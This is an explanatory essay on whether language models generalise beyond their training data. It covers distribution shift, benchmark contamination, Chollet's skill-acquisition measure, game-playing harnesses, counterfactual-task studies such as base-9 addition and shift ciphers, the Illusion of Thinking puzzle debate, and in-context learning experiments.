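# Whether language models generalise beyond their training data, and what long video games show

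## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, and it gets nearly all of its abilities from the text its developers trained it on. A model generalises when it applies what it has learned to new cases. Some researchers think language models succeed only at tasks that resemble their training data, while others think the models learn procedures that carry over to new situations. Part of this disagreement is about what "generalisation" means. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on the subject in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and found little agreement on what good generalisation is or which kinds matter most.

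Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In the later stage, reinforcement training, the model writes whole answers, a checking program or some other judge scores them, and the algorithm makes text like the high-scoring answers more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

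The training distribution is the range and frequency of all this material, including the problems from reinforcement training. For example, a corpus might hold millions of sums in base 10 but only a few hundred in base 9. A task is out of distribution if the training material covers it rarely or not at all.

### Kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known task. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a miniature language whose texts are strings of letters. It has two basic operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. A model trained on letter replacement with thousands of strings faces a new instance when it is given a string it hasn't seen. For decades, language researchers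 usually tested models this way. They shuffled the data, trained on most of it and tested on the rest.

Handling new combinations of known parts requires more generalisation. Suppose the model has seen letter replacement applied twice, and has seen each operation followed by the other, but has never seen the move applied twice. Applying the move twice is then a new combination of parts it already knows. If it had trained only on double replacement, the move itself would be new, and the same test would be much harder. Linguists and psychologists have long treated this ability to recombine as a foundation of human thought.

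A problem can also be longer or larger than anything in training while the task stays the same. For example, in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), researchers collected corrections to a model's plans on 10-by-10 mazes, then tested the corrections on 15-by-15 mazes from the same generating procedure.

Another case is a counterfactual task, which changes one rule of a familiar task. In base-9 addition, for example, 27 + 15 makes 43 instead of 42. The method of carrying digits still works, but the habit of carrying at ten now gives the wrong answer. The last case is a wholly new task, such as a video game made after the model's training ended, whose rules the player has to discover.

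A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another, and recent experiments test them separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), for example, distinguishes between longer problems, problems whose inputs have an unfamiliar structure, and problems that need a skill the training never exercised.

Such distinctions matter because a learned rule and a memorised association can produce identical answers on familiar inputs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows how to tell them apart in small models. During training, certain tokens always fill certain roles in a pattern, and the test reverses the assignment. The reversal should cause errors in a model that has memorised which token goes with which role, but not in one that has learned the rule.

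### Rare inputs and absent ones

The formal statement is short. Write *x* for an input, such as a question, and *y* for the correct output. Training examples come from one distribution, p_train(*x*, *y*), and test examples from another, p_test(*x*, *y*). Each splits into two factors:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*)

The first factor is how common an input is, and the second is which output goes with it. If both are the same in training and test, the test is within distribution. In the maze example only p(*x*) changes, because the inputs are larger but what counts as a correct path stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In label shift p(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input has a different correct output. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative about software but positive about mascara. They also point out that adding a label can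 remove the conflict. If a sum is labelled as base 9, it no longer contradicts the base-10 sums in the training data and is instead an unusual input with one right answer.

More training data helps with rare kinds of input, but not with kinds that have no chance of appearing in it. If inputs of some kind have probability *p*, and training draws *n* independent examples, the training data will include about *n* × *p* of them. At a probability of one in a billion, a trillion examples would include about a thousand. At probability zero, the expected number is zero however large the corpus grows, and the model has only what it can carry over from other inputs. Whether an input counts as absent, however, depends on which other inputs one groups with it. Most long sentences have never occurred before in exactly that form, yet nobody thinks it remarkable that a model can read them.

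Zhao and colleagues offer a bound that connects the distance between the two distributions to the error a model may make. Their measure of distance, Δ, is the total variation distance: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the loss on any one example is at most *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples,

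test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

The last term shrinks as examples accumulate, but the middle one does not. The inequality gives only an upper limit on error. Since the error cannot exceed *B*, the guarantee is empty once Δ reaches one half, and a model beyond that point may do well or badly. Δ also does not distinguish between kinds of novelty. If the training data contain no 15 by 15 mazes, a test made up of such mazes lies at the maximum distance of 1, and so does a test made up of games unlike anything on record. Both sides of the dispute can accept the inequality, but they disagree about what a model has learned that the two distributions might share, which is a question for experiments.

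### Why commercial models are hard to test

An experiment of this kind requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders do not know for the best-known models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often decline to name their sources. The boundary between covered and uncovered material also blurs as the corpus approaches a considerable share of the internet. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assume, without checking, that the test data differ from the training data. These researchers often had no way to check.

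The size of the training data would be a problem even without secrecy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a broad mixture of text benefits users by making many subjects more familiar to the model, but also makes it hard to state which subjects the mixture covers. One solution is to train a small model on text whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. A single typo is then unlike anything in the model's training data, which would not be true for a model trained on web text.

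The most damaging consequence is contamination, the presence of a test's answers, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well with no skill at the task. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of open corpora for the questions of widely used tests. In one large collection of web text, the search classed as contaminated 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many academic subjects, and 32.6 per cent of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These figures measure exposure, not how much it contributed to any model's score. Researchers can't make an equivalent count for a closed corpus, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signs can be weak, and small changes of wording can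 alter the verdict.

Tests can leak into training data without anyone acting in bad faith. People copy new tests into repositories and discussion forums, and the next crawl of the web collects them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even tests behind an access gate can leak indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output. Keeping the questions private helps, but when a whole field competes on one test, researchers gradually select the methods that suit it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) counts this as contamination in effect.

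Contamination therefore makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones, because it can raise a score but seldom lowers it. A failure on a leaked question still counts against a model, but a success is only weak evidence of ability.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a deeper objection to test scores. Even on a perfectly clean test, a high score shows only that the system has a skill, and skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. A developer who can use unlimited training data, or build in unlimited knowledge, can get a system to any level of skill at a chosen task. That skill hides how well the system would cope with something its makers had not prepared it for, and in Chollet's view, that ability is intelligence.

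He proposed to measure it as skill-acquisition efficiency: how little experience a system needs to become good at a task it was not prepared for. The full definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, it has the form of a ratio, averaged over a stated scope of tasks:

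intelligence ~ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the best solution to the practice material helps little with the test. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Two programs might reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. A skill test would score them equally, but Chollet's measure would score the first far higher, provided that it did not start with a built-in strategy for the game.

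ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests (puzzles, and more recently games, that the models have not seen), still builds on this argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as people do, and rejects the popular definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Outsiders also cannot calculate the ratio for a commercial language model, because its denominator is the sum of what the system knew and what it practised, and they can compute neither. That is a strong reason to choose tasks for which the model has almost no relevant experience.

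### How a language model plays a game

A language model cannot play a game on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a stateless text-completion engine, meaning that it takes in text (many models also take images), returns text and keeps no record of the exchange. To act in a game it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can perceive and change its surroundings; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's view; and controls, such as limits and checks. People in the field call the model and its harness together an agent.

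In a video game, the harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, along with the goal, a summary of recent events and any notes. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a request, perhaps to press "up" twice and then "A". The harness presses the buttons, captures the screen again and makes the next call. Each call is one step, whether it leads to one button press or many. The model receives no input between calls. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* points out that Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, does not see its character walk or hear it bump into a tree.

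Memory is the tightest constraint. A model's context window limits how much text and how many images it can take in at once. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 steps, and a long game takes many thousands. The simplest harness appends everything to the prompt until the window is full. *AgenticSTS* (2026), a study of a card game, describes an alternative that keeps the prompt to a fixed size and stores different types of memory in separate layers. Anyone designing such a harness must decide what to save and how to retrieve it. *PRO-LONG* (2026) treats this choice as particularly important because the more a harness saves, the harder it has usually been to find the relevant detail.

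A harness can also do part of the playing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes its job on the input side as turning raw signals into observations that the model can use. One harness may pass on only the picture, while another reads the game state, such as the player's position, directly from the game's memory and supplies it as text, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the picture. On the output side, a model that has to choose each button press must do more than one that can tell the harness to walk to a named place. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness may also control how the system recovers from failures and when it stops. The agent's results therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and two models tested in different harnesses have not done the same task.

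In 2025 Anthropic set Claude to play the 1996 Game Boy game *Pokémon Red*, giving it a basic memory, the pixels of the screen and functions for pressing buttons. A long game looked like a good test of generalisation. The usual tests required one answer at a time, and many of their questions had leaked. A game requires thousands of decisions that depend on one another, so an early mistake can set the model back by hours. Progress is easy to verify, and anyone who played the game as a child can judge how hard each part is. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that games are interesting tests because "they reflect so much of human thinking", and that a language model's first challenge is to work out what the pixels mean. The training data seemed to offer little direct help with that, since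 they are largely text and contain few records of game states and the actions that followed.

The training data contain a great deal about *Pokémon*, because the internet is full of guides to the game. A model may know from them which town comes next and which opponent to expect. The guides don't tell it how to cross a particular room, but they supply much of what a first-time player has to find out. *Pokémon Red* is therefore only partly a new task for a language model. Much of the novelty lies in the length of the game and in having to combine remembered facts with what is on the screen. Togelius and colleagues, whose argument NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises, want a stricter test, close in spirit to Chollet's. They want a system to learn an unfamiliar game from scratch, with no earlier exposure to it and no massive simulation, in about the time a skilled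 person needs, perhaps tens of hours.

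## 2022 to 2025: familiar tasks with one thing changed

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can still look for signs that it is reciting that data. They take a task the model does well, change one feature that should matter little to anyone who understands the task, and compare the scores. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) cites an early sign, a 2022 finding that language models calculate more accurately with numbers that appear often in their training data. By 2025, several groups had changed other features of familiar tasks, such as the number base of a sum, the key of a cipher, the names in a word problem and the size of a puzzle.

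### Changing a rule

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function that takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* under a set of background conditions *w*:

*y* = f_w(*x*)

For everyday addition, *x* is a pair of numbers and *w* includes the assumption that they are in base 10. An ordinary test changes *x* and asks for a sum the model may not have seen. Wu and colleagues changed *w* instead, which made each task counterfactual. A model with a general method of addition should do about as well in another base, while one that relies on patterns specific to base 10 should do much worse.

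The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column that adds up to nine is written as 0 and carries 1. The units add up to nine (7 + 2) and, with the carried 1, so do the tens (2 + 6 + 1). This leaves 0 in both columns and carries 1 into a third.

The team set 1,000 two-digit sums in each base for four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude, and Google's PaLM-2. GPT-4, the strongest, got every base-10 sum right and 23.4 per cent of the base-9 sums. When prompted to reason step by step, it got 98.2 per cent right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. A model might have scored poorly because it missed the instruction to use base 9, so the researchers also asked for the next whole number after a given one in that base. GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part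 of the gap.

There were eleven tasks in all. The table gives GPT-4's scores on six of them, with step-by-step prompts.

| Task | What the researchers changed | Familiar version (%) | Changed version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 became base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 |
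| Completing a set in the card game SET | One of the four matching rules is inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Logical deduction | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Placing objects on a map | The compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 |

The drops vary widely. Scores on logical deduction mostly held up. In the chess task, GPT-4 scored 53.6 per cent, which is close to what guessing would give because half the openings were legal. Yet it answered every check question about the new starting squares correctly.

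GPT-4 added more accurately in bases that are common in text than in the bases closest to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear in text more often than bases 9 and 11. Without step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 scored 82.3 per cent in base 8 and 63.0 in base 16, against 23.4 in base 9 and 38.4 in base 11. In one case the change made the task easier for PaLM-2, which placed objects more accurately when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down.

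The comparison assumes that both versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues admit that this is not always true, since base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average. They also did not test people, who might do worse in base 9 too, at least under time pressure. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's base-9 score rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. In base 8, a single example raised its score from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent. These figures describe the models of 2023, which reasoned at length only when prompted to.

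### Rare ciphers and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should find hard, then tested their predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They expected such a system to do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

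Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, and one method decodes them all. Three shifts are much more common than the rest in a large sample of web text: 1, the obvious choice for explaining the idea; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers.

The researchers told GPT-4 which shift applied, showed it an example and gave it 100 ordinary sentences to decode. It decoded 82 per cent correctly at a shift of 1 and 76 per cent at a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent at a shift of 2. It decoded at least half at a shift of 13, and less than 3 per cent at all the remaining shifts. It's hard to think of a measure of difficulty that would make 2 harder than both 1 and 3. Many of the wrong answers were fluent sentences. For example, at a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well,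 it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words that each formed a single token, so the letters were available to it even though language models receive tokens and not letters.

GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 per cent accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 per cent. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. A control task with numbers tested whether reverse order is simply harder. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on one and 82 per cent on the other.

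The second prediction, about likely answers, also held. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output)

In a cipher only one output fits the input, so the first factor, how well an output fits the input, should determine the answer. But the model estimates that factor imprecisely and gives some probability to several outputs. Suppose it gives the correct decoding a value of 0.6 and a near miss 0.4, but the near miss is ten times as common in ordinary text. The model then chooses the near miss. GPT-4 made the same sort of error when counting letters. It answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29, and 30 is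 much more common in text than 29.

McCoy and colleagues argued only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that the models cannot do them. They used simple prompts because comparing the two kinds of task doesn't require the best possible score on either.

### Errors that accumulate

Researchers can also change a task's length without changing its rules. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with many dependent steps, including multiplying long numbers. To work out 351 × 373 by hand, one multiplies 351 by each digit of 373, which gives 1,053, 2,457 and 1,053, then shifts these products into place and adds them to get 130,923. Each further digit in the second number requires another product.

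Dziri and colleagues proved that a small error rate is enough to ruin long multiplications. Let ε be the probability of a mistake in each product, and suppose that the final addition is always right. If the mistakes are independent, all *n* products are correct with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance of getting every product right is 94 per cent for three products and 36 per cent for fifty. Mistakes could cancel out and leave the right total, but the proof shows that the chance of this is below 10ᵐ × 0.1ⁿ, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of digits in the first and second numbers. This limit shrinks tenfold with each digit added to the second number. As *n* grows, a wrong answer becomes practically certain.

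The proof assumes that the error rate, ε, does not fall and that the solver does not go back to correct its work. It also does not establish how large ε is. With an error rate of one in a million, a model could multiply numbers thousands of digits long. A careless person with a pencil would also fail more often on longer problems, so this decline is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

Wu and colleagues also compared two-digit with four-digit sums. On the longer sums, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 38.6 to 14.6 per cent in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. Errors compounding across columns could partly explain the base 9 decline instead. If GPT-4 got each column right about 62 per cent of the time, it would solve about 39 per cent of two-digit sums and 15 per cent of four-digit ones, close to the actual figures. The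 fit is worse for three-digit sums, where the same calculation predicts 24 per cent and GPT-4 scored 32.2.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The mildest change keeps a task's rules and length the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of change to GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so models might have trained on it. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers.

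In an invented example, Sophie has 12 marbles and buys 3 bags of 5, for a total of 27. The template replaces her name and the three numbers, so a variant might give Omar 47 marbles and 6 bags of 18, for a total of 155. The team tested 25 models and found lower scores on the variants, which they took as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning. They also made a set of variants with an irrelevant clause, comparable to a remark that four of the marbles are blue. A reader who understands the question ignores the colour, but a system that matches surface patterns may try to use the four in the calculation.

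Later work has weakened the main result. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all of them open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). A model that struggles with one variant of a problem is likely to struggle with the others, so the fifty variants are not independent evidence. Their statistical analysis therefore gave each template its own baseline difficulty, and they repeated it 2,000 times on random redraws of the templates. The change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

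They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Their measure sums the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question, which roughly tracks how many digits the model must handle. Sophie's problem scores 2.3 and Omar's 3.7. After allowing for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases, so harder arithmetic explained part of the apparent failure of reasoning. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats for the worked examples, two in plain language and two in Python code. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of them.

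These results are consistent with a real effect in some models. If none of the 20 models had a real drop, a 5 per cent threshold would flag about one of them on average, but it flagged eight. The general claim that language models lose accuracy when the names and numbers change does not hold, however. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models and the variants with irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not extend to either.

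Later scores suggest that the remaining effect is mostly a weakness of small models. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters still did worse on the variants than on GSM8K. Further training on the logical relations between quantities raised the score of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9 to 79.6 per cent on the variants. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) had already reported about 90 per cent on the variants for three larger models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B, with similar results on the original problems. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a successor that compares languages, still presents the drop as an established finding.

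### The same ciphers with a reasoning model

Reasoning models differed from earlier models much more on rare tasks than on problems with changed names and numbers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study on a preview version of o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. One pair of tasks was to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, which is common, or from the second letters, which is rare. GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent on the common task and 3 per cent on the rare one, while the o1 preview scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. Across all five pairs in the retest, the o1 preview did about equally well on the common and rare tasks.

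Scores so close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with *i*, so it had to compare later letters too. It then did clearly better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They also compared shifts of 13 and 12. The two were equally easy when the hidden sentence was ordinary English, but 12 was harder when the sentence was less likely.

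Like GPT-4, o1 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely one. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable, compared with 13 to 51 per cent for GPT-4. The gap grew from 38 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio fell from about four to one to about two to one.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it used. On the acronym task, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version and was almost as accurate, so longer reasoning apparently compensated for unfamiliarity. These results fit a method that the model can apply to both versions, using more tokens when the version is unfamiliar. They are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only recite, because second-letter acronyms are rare in text and a score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for lucky matches. McCoy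 and colleagues think the remaining sensitivity may arise as the model generates text, or as it favours one line of reasoning because the answer looks more plausible.

### Puzzles of increasing size

By 2025 reasoning models scored highly on mathematics competitions, which again raised the question of whether the answers had leaked into their training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, than on the 2024 edition, although human competitors had done better in 2025. The presence of the older questions in the training data would explain this. The Apple team turned to puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

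The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using one spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap ends of a row, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks.

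Each model had to write out its complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each move. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that did not reason at length. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

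Two further results surprised the researchers. The models wrote longer reasoning as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their token allowance remained. When the prompt contained the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that they only had to follow it, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

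Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had treated practical limits as failures of reasoning. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the experiment had scored models as failing at impossible puzzles.

Lawsen also calculated that, at about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit for most models. Some models had stopped their lists early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. In only a few trials, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and others gave correct programs in nearly all of these trials, using under 5,000 tokens.

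Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. The objections leave most of the remaining evidence in place. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Listing the moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short even though they have tokens left. That could explain a list that stops early, but not an illegal move, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around the fortieth move.

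Accumulating errors are a more serious alternative explanation, since a long list of moves offers many chances for a mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that they are not enough. If the first error tends to come near move 40, the error rate is about one in 40 moves, and at that rate a model would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. Randomness in how the model picks tokens was not the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with it switched off, slightly earlier than with it on.

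Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence than they seem. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, and the Tower of Hanoi program is a classroom exercise. A model could reproduce it from memory, a possibility the experiment was meant to rule out. The programs are also compatible with the original results, because a model may be able to state a procedure but not carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Its failure when given the algorithm in the prompt also suggests this. The two sides disagree about whether unaided execution matters. Lawsen regards much of it as typing, while Shojaee and colleagues compare it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can see whether they understand.

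Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. The gap is not clear evidence of an effect of familiarity, because the puzzles also differ in kind. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, as Lawsen notes, while River Crossing requires a search among alternatives.

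They also examined where correct solutions first appear in the models' written reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes evidence that this text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. The collapse in final answers doesn't depend on the analysis of written reasoning.

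The claim of a fundamental barrier goes furthest beyond the evidence. The experiment covered a handful of first-generation reasoning models, and each collapsed at a different problem size. The results show that each of these models has a limit, but they can't show that later models will have the same limit, or any limit at a size that matters.

### What is left after the drop

A drop in score shows that a model's success depends partly on familiarity, provided that the two versions are equally hard and the model understood the change. The cipher with a shift of 2 meets those conditions unusually well, because the shifts on either side of it are easier. But a model can depend on familiarity and still have learned a general method, and its remaining score on the unfamiliar version also needs explaining.

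GPT-4 got 23.4 per cent of the two-digit sums in base 9 right. Guessing cannot explain this score, because each sum has more than a hundred possible answers. Reciting base-10 answers cannot explain it either. This would work for sums such as 12 + 34, which is 46 in both bases, but the test can have contained hardly any of them, since Claude got 99.8 per cent of the base-10 sums right and only 0.2 per cent of those in base 9. GPT-4 must have either worked out some base-9 answers or remembered them from training.

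The worked examples favour the first explanation. Sixteen of them brought GPT-4 to 88.4 per cent on two-digit addition in base 9, although they covered very few of the several thousand possible sums. They would have been little help to a model that had only memorised answers. The chess score was 53.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so there is almost no success there for this explanation to account for. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They also found that models which did better on the familiar version of a task usually did better on the changed one, as one would expect if part of the skill carries over.

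Researchers can't easily measure how much of GPT-4's skill at base-10 addition carries over to base 9 without knowing how many base-9 sums were in its training data, so some studied small models trained from scratch instead.

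## 2022 to 2026: experiments in which the training data are known

Researchers who build the training data know exactly how often each task occurs in it. They can change that number and retrain the model, and for simple tasks they can calculate what a model would score from memory alone. A model that scores higher has learned something more general. Other researchers use models trained on real text and search that text for the documents that contributed to an answer. Neither approach works on a commercial model whose training data are secret. The purpose-built models are also usually small and their tasks artificial, and a search of real text may cover only part of what the model was trained on.

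### Learning a function from a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog". Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is how worked examples raised GPT-4's score on base-9 addition. But a model may only be recognising a task from its training, as it surely does with French vocabulary. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used numbers instead of words to test whether a model can learn a task it has not seen.

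Each of their prompts lists inputs and outputs of a hidden function *f*, then gives one more input whose output the model must predict:

*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *f*(*x*₂), …, *x*ₖ, *f*(*x*ₖ), *x*_query

In the main experiment, each input is a list of 20 random numbers. The function multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Every prompt has its own random weights, so the model has to work them out from the examples. Twenty examples give 20 equations with 20 unknowns, which is just enough to find the weights exactly. The team trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 32 million of these prompts and no text.

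The model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one here, reaches zero error after 20 examples. With fewer than 20 examples, the model did about as well as least squares.

Memorisation cannot explain these results. If the model had used the closest of the 32 million sets of weights from its training, its error would have been about 0.2. A second model, trained on only 10,000 sets of weights, was nearly as accurate as the original, although using the closest of those sets would have given an error of about 0.5.

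Garg and colleagues then tested the model on prompts unlike those in its training. In one test, the example inputs all had the same pattern of positive and negative signs, and the final input nearly always had a different one. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. Tripling the weights raised it to 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Least squares would have been exact in all three cases. So the model learned a procedure that works somewhat beyond the numbers it trained on, but not linear regression in general.

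The same training method also worked for more complicated functions, including small decision trees, which turn an input into a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning such trees. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on trees of exactly this shape. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use, its error fell to 0.31.

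### How many tasks a model needs

Garg and colleagues gave their main model a function with new weights in every prompt, but a real corpus contains a limited number of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the training data in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Their functions had eight weights, and each set of weights counted as one task. They added random noise to the outputs and compared the model's predictions with those of the best method for the tasks in the training data and the best method for all possible tasks.

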